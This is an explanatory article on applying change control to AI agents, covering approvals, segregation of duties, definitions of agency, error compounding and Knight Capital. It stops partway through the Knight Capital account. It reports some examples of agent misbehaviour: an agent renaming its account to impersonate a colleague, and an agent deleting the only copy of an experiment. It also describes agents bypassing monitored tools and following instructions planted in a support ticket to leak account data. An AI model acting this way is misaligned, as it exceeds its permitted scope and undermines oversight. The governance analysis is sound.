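# Agentic AI and change control: compliance when no person approves each action

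## Change control and AI agents

Change control is the procedure an organisation follows when it changes a computer system that people already depend on. One person requests the change, others assess and approve it, someone makes it, and the organisation keeps a record of who did what. Banks, hospitals, public bodies and software companies use some version of this procedure, and auditors check that they do.

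An AI agent is software in which an AI model repeatedly chooses an action towards a goal, carries it out and observes the result. Agents can run database commands, edit settings and release code, so they can make the changes that change control governs, often without a person being involved in each one. Most change control rules assume that a person proposes, approves and makes every change.

### One ordinary change

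ITIL is a widely used body of guidance on running IT services. IT Process Maps' *Change Management* says that ITIL defines a change as the addition, modification or removal of anything that could affect those services. For example, an insurer wants its call-centre staff to record each customer's preferred spoken language. The production database, the live one that the business runs on, has no field for this, so somebody has to add a column to the customer table.

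The call-centre manager files a ticket that states what she wants and why. The manager responsible for the database then authorises work to start. GAO's *FISCAM* (2026), the manual auditors use to examine US federal information systems, directs them to look for this authorisation and for documents that link the finished code to it. This step guards against pointless work and against code with no legitimate origin, since a programmer who adds a field for his own purposes has no ticket for it.

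In the impact assessment that follows, a database engineer works out what else the new field affects. The command that adds it might lock the customer table for several minutes and halt work in the call centre. A nightly export to the billing system might read columns by position and start putting languages in the postcode field. Security and privacy staff also review the change, since a preferred language can suggest where a customer comes from.

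A change authority uses the assessment to approve or refuse the change. For a modest change, the authority may be one designated manager. If the change is risky, the authority may take advice from a change advisory board, a committee that reviews proposed changes. The approver can catch problems the engineer has no reason to notice, such as a release date that falls on the busiest day of the month.

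Next, a tester who did not write the command runs it on a copy of the database and checks that the export still works. The test uses invented customer records because real ones in a test system create a separate risk. Approval comes twice, before anyone builds the change and after the test results are in. The Missouri Office of Administration, whose procedure follows federal guidance, also places final approval after analysis and testing and before implementation.

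A database administrator, rather than the programmer, then runs the command in production. GAO says programmers should not be able to move code into production or access the data there. Otherwise a programmer could get one version tested and release another.

The engineer has also written a rollback plan, which sets out how to undo the change and who decides to do so. Removing the column is easy on the first evening, because it is empty. After a week of calls, removing it would delete every preference staff have typed in, so the plan needs a step that saves those entries first.

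Finally, the ticket becomes the record of the request, the assessment, the test results, both approvals, the time of the change and the name of the person who made it. The administrator also updates the baseline configuration, the agreed description of how the system is set up. Monitoring software can later compare the live system with that baseline. A field that appears in only one of them is either a paperwork mistake or an unauthorised change.

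### Normal, pre-approved and emergency changes

The insurer's new field is a normal change, so it goes through the whole procedure, with an assessment in proportion to its risk. Normal changes do not always need a committee's approval. *Change Enablement*, a guide from Metro State, a US university, notes that the current version of ITIL encourages organisations to spread the authority to approve changes, for instance through review by a colleague or automated testing.

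When a type of change recurs often and seldom goes wrong, an organisation can approve the whole class once instead of assessing each change separately. ITIL calls this a "standard change", though "pre-approved change" describes it better. Metro State's *Change Management* gives the conditions: a defined trigger starts the change, the tasks are documented and proven, authority exists in advance, and the risk is usually low. *ITSM for high-velocity teams*, from the software company Atlassian, gives examples such as adding storage and replacing a failing router with an identical working one. It also cites reports from some companies that they can automate as many as 70% of such changes. The approval covers only a known series of steps. If the insurer added fields every week with the same tested script, it could pre-approve that script, but the approval would not cover other ways of altering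 the table.

In an emergency, approval comes after the change. If a fault is corrupting claims payments, an engineer fixes it first, often with much broader access than the job normally carries. Soon afterwards, under the practice GAO describes, the fix goes through the same review, testing and approval as a scheduled change. Administrators also periodically check the log of emergency changes for any that never received final approval.

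### Segregation of duties, prevention and detection

At least five people worked on the insurer's one column. Some of that division reflects specialisation, but much of it is deliberate segregation of duties, the rule that no single actor may request, approve and carry out the same change or transaction. Errors and wrongful acts are less likely to go unnoticed when each person's work checks somebody else's. GAO lists authorising, programming, testing and implementing a change as duties to keep apart. It also says that a system's administrators should not maintain the tools that log activity on it, or review the reports those tools produce. Somebody who can both alter a database and edit its log can hide the alteration.

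GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards* (the "Green Book", which management at US agencies must follow) acknowledges that two employees who collude can defeat the rule. The rule is also expensive, and a three-person IT department may not have enough people to follow it. In that case management needs another control, such as a supervisor who reviews the work or someone who checks the logs afterwards.

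Controls also differ in when they act. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for the auditors of US listed companies. Its *AS 2201* distinguishes two kinds of control over financial reporting. Preventive controls aim to stop errors or fraud from occurring, and detective controls aim to find errors or fraud that have already occurred. In the insurer's case, the approval and the programmer's lack of access to production are preventive controls, and the comparison with the baseline is a detective control.

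The value of a detective control depends on how quickly errors are corrected. If the check runs weekly, a faulty export can send bad postcodes to billing for six days before anybody looks. Under the GAO standards, managers should consider preventive controls first, because they generally use fewer resources, and add detective controls where a risk needs both. If prevention would work better but management cannot put it in place, detection has to become stronger and faster.

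### How an agent works

Definitions of agentic AI differ, but the core mechanism is fairly uniform. A person gives the agent a goal. The agent's model, usually a large language model, produces a plan and a first step. If the step needs a tool (a function that lets the agent read or change something outside itself), the model's output specifies the tool and the values to pass to it. Ordinary software around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input for the next turn. The model then selects another step based on that result, and the loop continues until the model's output indicates that the goal is met, the surrounding software stops it, or a person intervenes.

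The model itself never touches the database. It emits text, and other software acts on that text. This is why the remaining parts matter so much for control. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes them:

- **Instructions** are the standing text that gives the agent its role and limits.
- **Memory** holds information from earlier steps or earlier sessions.
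- **Tools** might include a database query, a file editor or a payment function. One agent can also call another as a tool.
- **Permissions** determine what each tool may see, use or change. They belong to a wider group of controls that also includes automatic checks on the agent's behaviour and requirements for human approval.
- **Logs** record the agent's actions and decisions.

Instructions and permissions can express the same limit but work differently. An instruction never to delete a table is text added to the model's input, and the model will probably follow it. A database account without the right to delete is a system-enforced limit, because the command fails whatever the model produces.

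One of IMDA's cases is Dayos, a business-automation company that runs an agent on its internal IT tickets. When a connection between two systems fails, the agent checks logs, queries the systems involved, identifies a probable cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve before anything runs. A script could perform any of those checks, but a person would have set its steps and branches before it started. The agent's third query depends on how the model interpreted the results of the first two.

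### The same change, made by an agent

Suppose the insurer has an agent with read and write access to its databases and no approval requirement. The call-centre manager tells it that her staff need to record customers' preferred language. The agent reads the structure of the database, finds no suitable field, and chooses the customer table over another that could hold one. It writes a command to add the column and runs it on the test copy, where the nightly export fails. It reads the export script, sees that the script picks out columns by position, rewrites it, and reruns the test, which passes. The agent then applies both changes to production, runs a query to confirm that the column exists, and closes the ticket with a short summary, all within a few minutes of the request.

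| Step | Ordinary change | Agent's run |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Manager files a ticket; the database's manager agrees to the work | Manager states a goal |
| Impact assessment | Engineer, with security and privacy staff | Agent discovers the export problem by testing; nobody considers privacy |
| Approval | Change authority, before building and again before release | None |
| Testing | A tester who did not write the command | Agent tests its own work |
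| Implementation | Database administrator | Agent |
| Rollback plan | Engineer writes it in advance | None, unless the instructions call for one |
| Record | Ticket with assessment, approvals and names | Log of tool calls, plus the agent's summary |

The agent's work in this example is competent, and arguably better than a hurried engineer's. But the only human step left is the manager's initial request, in which the manager mentioned neither the customer table nor the export script. The insurer could restore any of the missing steps, for example by making the agent wait for an administrator before it writes to production.

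### Action-space and autonomy

That waiting step would restrain the agent by reducing its autonomy, while a cut in its permissions would do so by reducing its action-space. Action-space is the range of actions an agent can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions on them. Autonomy is how far the agent, rather than a person or a fixed procedure, decides which steps to take. If the insurer withdraws write access to production, the agent has a smaller action-space but is just as free to choose its steps within it. If the insurer instead leaves the access in place and requires approval before each production command, the agent can still take the same actions, but with less autonomy.

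IMDA uses a software engineering agent to illustrate the combinations of action-space and autonomy. With a small action-space and little autonomy, the agent can list the files in a directory but needs approval to open one. With more autonomy, it can search and read any file to diagnose a fault, but it still cannot change anything. An agent with a large action-space and little autonomy can browse the web and modify files, but only with approval at each step or by following a fixed procedure. With a large action-space and a lot of autonomy, it writes, tests and deploys code independently.

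IMDA describes human involvement on a scale. At one end, a person reviews and approves every action. Further along, the agent needs approval only for significant steps, such as any write to a database, and then only for critical ones, such as deleting a database. At the far end, a person only observes and may audit the actions afterwards.

Other writers divide the ground a little differently. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, use "agency" for something close to action-space, but include the information a system can see as well as what it can do. They grade it in five levels:

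1. reasoning over text that somebody supplies;
2. using safe local tools;
3. reading external sources;
4. making external writes that are cheap to undo;
5. making external writes that are costly to undo, such as payments and final submissions.

Their autonomy scale also has five levels, based on the person's role, from an operator who commands each sub-task to an observer who monitors.

Safin and Balta point out that whether an action is reversible depends on the action and how difficult or damaging it would be to undo in practice, not on who authorised it. A manager's signature does not make a payment easier to recover. The insurer's column shows that reversibility can also change over time, since the same command is easy to undo on Monday but destroys a week of customer preferences by Friday.

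### Changes by an agent and changes to an agent

The discussion so far covers changes that agents make to other systems. An agent is also a live system that people change, for example by moving it to a newer model, rewording its instructions, connecting another tool or widening a permission. Each of these fits ITIL's definition of a change, and each can alter what the agent does on every later task, even though the systems it works on have not changed.

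Standard change management may work well enough for changes to the models underlying an agent system. PwC Singapore runs a system of three agents that draft sections of internal reports. According to IMDA, the team that built the system watches for changes in the underlying models and puts updates through the firm's standard change management, so individual users do not have to deal with them.

The two kinds of change can also happen together. If the insurer's agent saves a note to its memory that the billing export used to read columns by position, it has changed itself while changing something else, because its next run will start from different text.

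## Deciding whether a system counts as agentic

The insurer's agent is easy to classify because a model chose every step and wrote to a live database. Most systems a compliance officer has to classify are harder. Published definitions differ enough that the same system can be an agent under one and not another. This does little harm when each definition is used for the purpose it was written for, but it causes trouble when an organisation borrows one to set the scope of its change control policy.

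### What the definitions turn on

IMDA's framework is voluntary. The current version, 1.5, dates from May 2026 and incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA acknowledges that there is no consensus on what an AI agent is, but says agents usually plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. This description doesn't settle borderline cases, because it covers only what is usual and doesn't specify how much independence an agent needs. The framework focuses on agents built on generative AI models, though IMDA notes that other agents exist, including some that follow deterministic rules.

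The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a broad description of agents and a narrower one. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, which NIST published in February 2026, describes agents as "capable of autonomous actions", a phrase that might also cover a nightly backup. A month earlier, in a request for information in the Federal Register, NIST (2026) described an agent system as at least one generative model plus software that gives the model tools for "discretionary actions". This narrower description excludes the backup, which has no discretion, and most older software, which has no generative model.

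The request sought comment on an even narrower set of systems. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, it covered only those that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". It excluded chatbots and systems that look up documents to answer questions, unless someone had set them up to act autonomously. That scope suits an inquiry into the security of agents, but it would be too narrow for a privacy policy because it leaves out an agent that reads every customer file and changes nothing.

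An older definition comes from two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. Their *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines an AI agent as an "automated entity that senses and responds to its environment" and acts to achieve its goals. "Automated" means working without human intervention under specified conditions. The definition doesn't require the system to choose its own steps, so a thermostat nearly qualifies.

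The same standard counts a system as autonomous only if it can change its own goal, or the domain people intended it for, without outside intervention, control or oversight. The insurer's agent worked towards a goal that the call-centre manager gave it, so it was not autonomous in this sense. A supplier could therefore truthfully say that its coding agent is not autonomous under the ISO/IEC standard, even if the agent releases code all night with nobody watching. Anyone who sees "autonomous" in a contract should find out which definition the supplier means.

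The oldest and widest of these definitions comes from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law for US states. Michigan Legislature's *MCL 450.832* is one enacted version of the Act's definitions. An "electronic agent" is a program or other automated means that somebody uses to start an action or respond to a record "without review or action by an individual". The absence of a person was therefore already the deciding feature in 1999.

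The drafters give two simple examples of electronic agents, an online bookshop's machine that takes and confirms an order and a carmaker's computer that orders from a supplier when incoming information falls within pre-programmed parameters. Both qualify although people fixed every step. The drafters could use such a wide definition because its main consequence was mild. A contract made this way is valid, and the machine's actions bind whoever uses it, whether or not anyone reviewed the transaction. The drafters also foresaw that advances in AI might produce agents able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts free to read the definition accordingly. However, the Act concerns dealings between two or more parties, so it would apply to an agent's purchase of cloud storage but not to the insurer's new column.

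The EU AI Act does not define agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that people use the term for different kinds of artefact, and that the Act covers agents through its definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model. The definition of an AI system, quoted in full in SCL's *European Commission publishes draft guidelines on AI system definition* (2025), includes machine-based systems that have "varying levels of autonomy" and, most importantly, infer from their input how to generate outputs such as recommendations or decisions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) provides guidance on doubtful cases.

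Under EU law, an organisation's duties depend mainly on whether its system is an AI system and what it is for, so the organisation gains little by arguing over whether the system is an agent. For example, an agent meant to interact with people has been subject to transparency rules since 2 August 2026. Agency still matters in one respect, because regulators can consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether to designate it as posing systemic risk, which brings further duties for its provider. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

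Some writers also distinguish "agentic AI" from an "AI agent". The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) compares the features that existing definitions mention most often. The OECD's summary of that work, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, concludes that the two terms are not interchangeable. "Agentic AI" generally refers to several co-ordinated agents that divide up a complex objective and pursue it over a long period, but IMDA's "agentic AI system" can consist of a single agent.

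### Wide and narrow scope

Two systems show how much these definitions differ. One is a script that orders more stock when a warehouse's count falls below 100. The other is a single coding agent that can release its own work to production.

| Definition | Stock-ordering script | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC, "AI agent" | Arguably | Yes |
| ISO/IEC, "autonomous" | No | No |
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, "electronic agent" | Yes | Yes, though the Act matters only when the agent deals with another party |
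| NIST, "AI agent system" | No | Yes |
| IMDA, common features of agents | No | Yes |
| OECD, "agentic AI" | No | No, unless it works in a co-ordinated group |
| EU AI Act, "AI system" | No, if people wrote all its rules | Yes |

If a bank copied the 1999 definition into its policy on agents, the policy would cover every scheduled job the bank runs, possibly thousands. Reviewers would spend most of their time on backups and reports, and would probably give the few systems that choose their own steps the same cursory look. The OECD's usage of "agentic AI" is too narrow, since a policy based on it would leave out the coding agent in the table. A narrow definition also gives project teams a reason to describe their systems in ways that keep them out of scope.

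A sensible compromise is for the organisation to register everything that acts without a person, which takes little effort, and then assign additional controls only to the entries that need different treatment from a script.

### Four questions

For change control, the systems that need different treatment are those that make changes nobody specified beforehand. Four questions pick them out:

1. Who chooses the steps?
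2. Can the system alter anything outside itself?
3. How many actions pass between human decisions?
4. Could somebody list its steps in advance?

The first and fourth determine whether the system is agentic, and the second and third determine how much that matters for change control. An agent that can only read files is still an agent, but it makes no changes to approve.

**Who chooses the steps?** A system is agentic if a model picks the next step after seeing the result of the last. If a person wrote the steps and branches before the run, it is conventional automation, however long the program is. IMDA points out that an agent with a detailed operating procedure has fewer decisions to make than one told to use its own judgement. But unless other software enforces that procedure, the model is still choosing the steps, so the system still counts as agentic.

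**Can the system alter anything outside itself?** This includes sending an email, making a payment, calling another agent that has write access, and producing output that another program acts on automatically. Safin and Balta describe an agent that scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. They treat it as read-only because it cannot alter any system of record. That seems right for most purposes, although the dashboard does change and staff may act on a mistaken briefing. If a compliance system imported those briefings and adjusted its own rules, the answer would clearly be yes.

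**How many actions pass between human decisions?** The count starts at the last point where a person could have refused. IMDA's scale of human involvement has four named levels. IMDA doesn't specify how many actions pass between decisions at each level, but the number clearly grows from one level to the next.

| IMDA's level | When a person decides | What happens between decisions |
|---|---|---|
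| Agent proposes, human operates | Before every action | Nothing |
| Agent and human collaborate | Before significant steps, such as a payment; the person can also pause the agent or take over | Mostly reading and minor actions |
| Agent operates, human approves | At critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount | Many actions, including ordinary writes |
| Agent operates, human observes | Never during the task; an audit may follow | The whole task |

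One agent can be at several levels of autonomy at once. A coding agent might run tests without approval but need a person's approval before it accesses a database, so it is more useful to record a level for each kind of action than for the whole product. The numbering also varies between scales. The fourth of Safin and Balta's five levels, where a person approves consequential actions, corresponds roughly to the third of IMDA's four. "Level 4 autonomy" in a supplier's document is therefore ambiguous unless the supplier names the scale.

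**Could somebody list its steps in advance?** This question checks the answer to the first, because people often describe a system as following a fixed process when its diagram is fixed but its steps are not. An engineer could write down every sequence a script might go through, including what happens after an error, although the job would be tedious. Hardly anyone doing the same for the insurer's agent would have listed "rewrite the billing export".

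A list of tools can't replace a list of steps, because a single tool may allow many different actions. A shell, the program engineers use to type commands to a computer, may count as one tool, but it accepts almost any command. "Computer use" agents are an extreme case. Their complete tool list may have one entry, but IMDA describes them as operating a screen, mouse and keyboard and being able to do whatever a person could do with a computer and browser.

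The answer also matters for pre-approved changes, since an organisation cannot document and prove steps that it cannot list.

### Five systems

| System | Who chooses the steps | Alters anything outside itself | Actions between human decisions | Steps listable in advance | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly script | Its programmer | Yes | Thousands | Yes | No |
| Invoice robot | Its designer | Yes, the ledger | A whole batch | Yes | No |
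| Credit-scoring model | Its designer; there is one step | No | None, if a person decides on the loan | Yes | No |
| Fixed workflow with one language-model step | Its designer, though the model may select a branch | Usually | A whole run | Usually | Usually not |
| Coding agent with deployment rights | The model | Yes, production | Possibly hundreds | No | Yes |

Suppose the nightly script copies new insurance policies from the insurer's database to its billing system. It might update 100,000 records while everyone is asleep, with less human involvement than many agents have. A programmer wrote each step, another person can read them in an afternoon, and tomorrow's run will follow the same logic, so the insurer can approve the script once and then control changes to it. A definition based on the absence of a person would nevertheless count the script as agentic.

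A software robot that processes invoices opens the accounts program and types in the supplier, date and amount from each one. It sends an invoice in the wrong currency to a queue for staff because somebody wrote a rule telling it to. Some robots use an AI model to read invoices with unfamiliar layouts. The model may misread an amount, and the error may be expensive, but this doesn't make the robot agentic, because it still carries out the same steps. The system becomes agentic if the model also decides how to resolve a problem invoice and can email the supplier, correct the purchase order or create a new supplier record. It may still be running under the old robot's name and approval. The new power to create supplier records deserves particular attention, since setting up a fake supplier is a well-known way to obtain a fraudulent payment.

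The credit-scoring model takes an applicant's details and returns a number. ISO/IEC calls such an output a prediction and notes that decisions and actions may follow it. If the lender's software automatically refuses every applicant who scores below 600, it alters the applicant's record, but under a rule that a person wrote. Neither the model nor the software is agentic. The fourth question is about the steps, which are known even if nobody can predict a particular applicant's score.

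The test for whether a system is agentic is used to decide how to control the system's changes, and it doesn't determine which laws apply. A credit-scoring model that fails the test can still be strictly regulated, because the high-risk areas in the EU AI Act include access to essential services, which covers credit scoring of individuals. The law firm Arthur Cox gives 2 December 2027 as the new deadline for systems in those areas. A coding agent that meets every part of the test may fall outside all the high-risk areas.

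For the fixed workflow, suppose the insurer receives complaints by email. A language model sorts each one into one of six categories, and ordinary software files it in the matching queue and sends a standard acknowledgement. The model's output selects the branch, but people wrote all six branches, and the software can reject any other answer. The workflow is therefore conventional automation with an unusually flexible sorting step.

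A small redesign can change that. Suppose the model writes a database command instead of a category, and the next step runs it. The diagram still shows one model step between two ordinary ones, but nobody can list beforehand the commands that the next step might run. If the workflow also returns error messages to the model so that it can try again, the insurer has built an agent, whatever the diagram shows.

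The coding agent is the clearest case of the five. NIST reports that agents can now work autonomously for hours. Requiring human approval before each release would change only the third answer. A person would then decide before anything reached production, though one decision might cover several hundred edits and test runs. The system would remain agentic because the model would still have chosen the edits.

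### Borderline cases

Mixed systems will probably be the most common difficulty. IMDA reports that most agentic implementations in businesses combine deterministic rules with some autonomy. A single answer for the whole system is misleading, so the organisation does better to apply the questions to each part. If a fixed workflow hands failed transactions to an agent for diagnosis, the diagnosis stage is agentic and the rest is not. That division holds only if the agent has separate permissions, because an agent that runs under the same account as the whole workflow can do anything the workflow can.

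Older planning software is harder to classify. ISO/IEC defines planning as computation that composes a workflow from a set of actions to reach a goal, and programs did this long before language models. Suppose a program works out the order in which to restart 400 servers without interrupting a service. Nobody wrote down the order beforehand, but every step is one of a few known actions, and if the program is deterministic, an engineer can generate the plan, read it and approve it before anything restarts. It seems reasonable to treat this as conventional automation, though a reviewer could justifiably disagree, particularly if the program recalculated its plan after each restart.

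When the first and fourth questions leave real doubt, the second is a reasonable tiebreaker. If the system can make changes that are hard to undo, the organisation should treat it as agentic, since a mistake would only add a few hours of unnecessary review. If it can only produce drafts, the lighter classification is probably fine. Treating every doubtful system as agentic would make the definition too wide again.

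If it is unclear whether a system counts as agentic, sometimes the better course is to redesign it so that it clearly does not. IMDA observes that deterministic workflows may serve some uses better than agents. If a model chooses between only four responses in practice, the organisation can write those four as fixed branches and have the software refuse anything else. The system becomes less flexible, but the organisation's existing procedures can handle it.

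### Product labels

Suppliers sell chatbots as "agents" and agents as "assistants" or "workflow automation". Even an accurate label describes the product as sold, but the answers to the four questions depend on how the customer sets it up. For example, two teams can buy the same coding tool. One gives it a read-only copy of the code and asks it to explain faults. The other gives it deployment rights and turns off the approval prompts. Only the second team has a system that changes production, although both have the same contract and software inventory entry.

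Better evidence comes from the system as it runs. A reviewer can ask for a list of tools and their permissions, the approval settings that software enforces, and the logs of several real runs. Running the same request twice on identical test data also helps. If the steps differ, that is strong evidence that nobody fixed them in advance. Two matching runs prove much less, because a model may happen to make the same choices twice.

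On 29 September 2026 President Trump issued an executive order directing US federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The law firm Wiley (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, explains that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording. For the purposes of the order, the new term includes the existing statutory definition of AI, so the order does not change which technologies federal law covers. That could still change, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, a period that ended in late November, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

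The new vocabulary already appears in material that compliance teams use. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to adapt NIST's catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI system. Its planned guidance now refers to "SI Agent Systems", with separate sets of controls for single agents and for several agents working together. NIST has not altered its earlier publications, so anyone looking for its guidance on agents needs to search for both "AI agent" and "SI agent".

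## Why approving an agent does not approve its actions

The insurer's nightly script updates 100,000 records with nobody watching. Auditors can accept this because the insurer's approval of the script also covers what the script does. The insurer's agent, also unwatched, added one column and rewrote one export. Even if the insurer had formally approved the agent beforehand, through the same process as the script, that approval would not have covered the rewritten export, because nobody who signed it could have known the agent would do that.

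### What an approval of a program covers

An organisation can approve a script once and run it for years because of some reasoning that change policies seldom spell out:

1. A person writes the program, so its steps exist as text before it runs.
2. Other people read the text and test the program.
3. Given the same data, the program does the same thing in production as it did in the test.
4. Whoever approved the program has therefore approved the actions it takes, until somebody edits it.

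Change control puts much effort into catching edits because even a one-line edit that nobody reviewed breaks the link between the approval and the actions.

An agent's steps do not exist as text before it runs, so a reviewer cannot approve them in advance. The reviewer can read the agent's instructions, tools and permissions, and can note which model it uses, but the model chooses the steps during the run. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that an agent cannot be verified at design time because "there is no single behavior to verify". The same agent may take a different number of steps each time it does the same task. If it can run code, it may also write itself a new tool, such as a function that sends email without using the email tool the organisation monitors.

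*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was and then start a server. The agent had logged into the company chat as an administrator. Instead of searching the directory for Turner, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The account's permissions allowed all of this, but someone who approved "an agent with access to the company chat" would hardly have been approving this use of it.

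In other cases, a combination of steps is unacceptable even though each step is acceptable on its own. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a database and then emails somebody outside the company. The agent may need both permissions for its routine work, and ordinary access controls cannot distinguish a routine email from one that leaks what the agent has just read. A reviewer who checks the tools one by one will therefore approve each of them.

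Text that an agent reads can also change what it does. If an attacker writes instructions into a support ticket, an agent that reads the ticket may follow them and disclose a customer's account data, whereas a script that copies the ticket to another system would copy the instructions without following them.

Even an approval of one specific action can go out of date. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026), some of whose authors work for a company in this field, describes an insurance claim for $4,800, just under the $5,000 level that requires senior review. An agent approves the claim, but before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval was valid when the agent gave it, but it no longer justifies the payment. An earlier approval of the agent itself justifies the payment even less, because it was given before the claim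 existed.

### Counting the possible runs

Suppose a script has 15 steps, four yes/no branches and no loops. Each branch at most doubles the number of routes through the script, so there are at most 2⁴ = 16. A reviewer can trace them all in an afternoon, and a tester can prepare data that forces each one. The count does not include differences in data, so a route that works for most customers might still fail for one whose name contains an apostrophe.

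If an agent has 12 tools and can call them in any order, with repeats, there are 12¹⁵ possible sequences of 15 calls, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁶. A reviewer who checked one per second would need almost 500 million years. This count leaves out the arguments, the values the agent passes to each tool. Deleting a test table and deleting the customer table are the same call with different arguments. If each call had only ten possible arguments, the total would be 10¹⁵ times larger.

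However, most of those sequences are nonsense that a competent model would almost never produce. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured how much agents vary in practice. He gave six models 19 short office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender, and ran each task ten times. Ten runs of a task produced 1.6 to 3.3 different tool sequences on average, depending on the model. The arguments passed to the tools varied more than the sequences, scoring 0.69 compared with 0.87 on a scale where 1 means that all runs match. Much of that variation was harmless, such as a differently worded search.

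With so many possible runs, nobody can review them all. That doesn't mean agents behave erratically, and testing can tell an organisation a good deal about what an agent usually does, but less about what it does in unusual cases. Yagubyan's harder tasks took only about three calls on average, and his simulated tools always returned the same answer to the same input. In production, the data changes every day and people make vague requests. When Yagubyan made the requests vague, the score for arguments fell to 0.52, from 0.72 for clear ones. The models he tested, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, are also old now, and current ones may be more consistent.

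Clean test runs are also weaker evidence for an agent than for the script. A tester can test every one of the script's 16 routes, but can only sample the agent's. If an agent goes wrong in 3% of runs, a hundred test runs will all come out clean about 5% of the time, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A hundred clean runs are therefore only moderate evidence that the failure rate is below 3%, and only if the tests resemble the real work.

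Retries are an example of the same problem. If a script's payment request times out, it can resend the identical request with the same reference number, and the bank can discard the duplicate. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent's model generates the request again, so the second request may differ from the first, and a reference number derived from the first may not match it. If the first payment went through, the supplier may be paid twice.

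### How errors add up

Suppose each action has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that a 100-action task contains no errors is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. If an organisation ran 200 such tasks a day, about 19 would contain at least one error. For a 1,000-action task, the chance of no errors falls to about 37%.

The same formula gives the length of task an agent can handle. If *p* is the chance that a step is correct and *s* is the success rate the organisation wants, the longest task is ln *s* / ln *p* steps. For a 50% chance of no errors, that is about 69 steps at a 1% error rate per step and 693 at 0.1%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the formula to show that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. But if an organisation responds to a better model by giving it tasks ten times as long, it may have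 as many faulty tasks as before.

These figures assume that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent and that nobody, including the agent, corrects a mistake. Real agents break all of these assumptions, so their success rate can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on chains of dependent tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of individual tasks on average. The formula predicts about 35% success over a chain of 20 tasks, but the model achieved 72.7%. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which did not recheck every intermediate result. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports the opposite for a smaller model, Qwen3 30B, which succeeded on 22% of long tasks when the formula predicted 33%.

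The formula fails partly because errors cluster. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs, with human annotators marking where each run first went wrong. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. For agents operating computers, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

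At the same average error rate, clustered errors leave more runs error-free than independent errors do, but the runs that go wrong contain more errors. If the software engineering figures held throughout a run, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong. About 25% of 28-step runs would then be error-free if errors were independent, compared with about 42% if they were clustered. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It concludes that runs tend to go either fine or badly wrong.

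A derailed run is a particular problem for change control because later changes build on the first mistake. If the insurer's agent wrongly concludes that a table is unused, it may delete the table, then the reports that draw on it, and then the job that fills it. Each deletion makes sense given the one before, and the insurer has to reverse all of them.

Whether an agent recovers from a mistake depends heavily on the feedback it gets. Software engineering agents overlooked their own mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, which Rahman and colleagues attribute to failing tests and error messages. The insurer's agent found the export problem because the test run failed, but skipping the privacy review caused no failure that could have alerted it.

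A successful result is also weak evidence that the agent's steps were acceptable. Rahman and colleagues' safety audit found 65 unsafe actions, three-quarters of them irreversible, and some occurred in runs that counted as solved. One agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Such actions were rare, but a reviewer who looked only at the finished project would have missed them.

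### Knight Capital

Well before AI agents existed, stock markets had to deal with software that acted faster than people could approve its actions. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule on brokers' access to exchanges. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) noted that a trading algorithm could place more than 1,000 orders per second. If one malfunctioned and repeatedly ordered 300 shares at $20 each, it could place 120,000 orders worth $720 million if nobody noticed for two minutes.

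Something worse happened on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) begins its account years earlier, with a Knight program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. One of the program's functions, Power Peg, used a counter to stop sending orders once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

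In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

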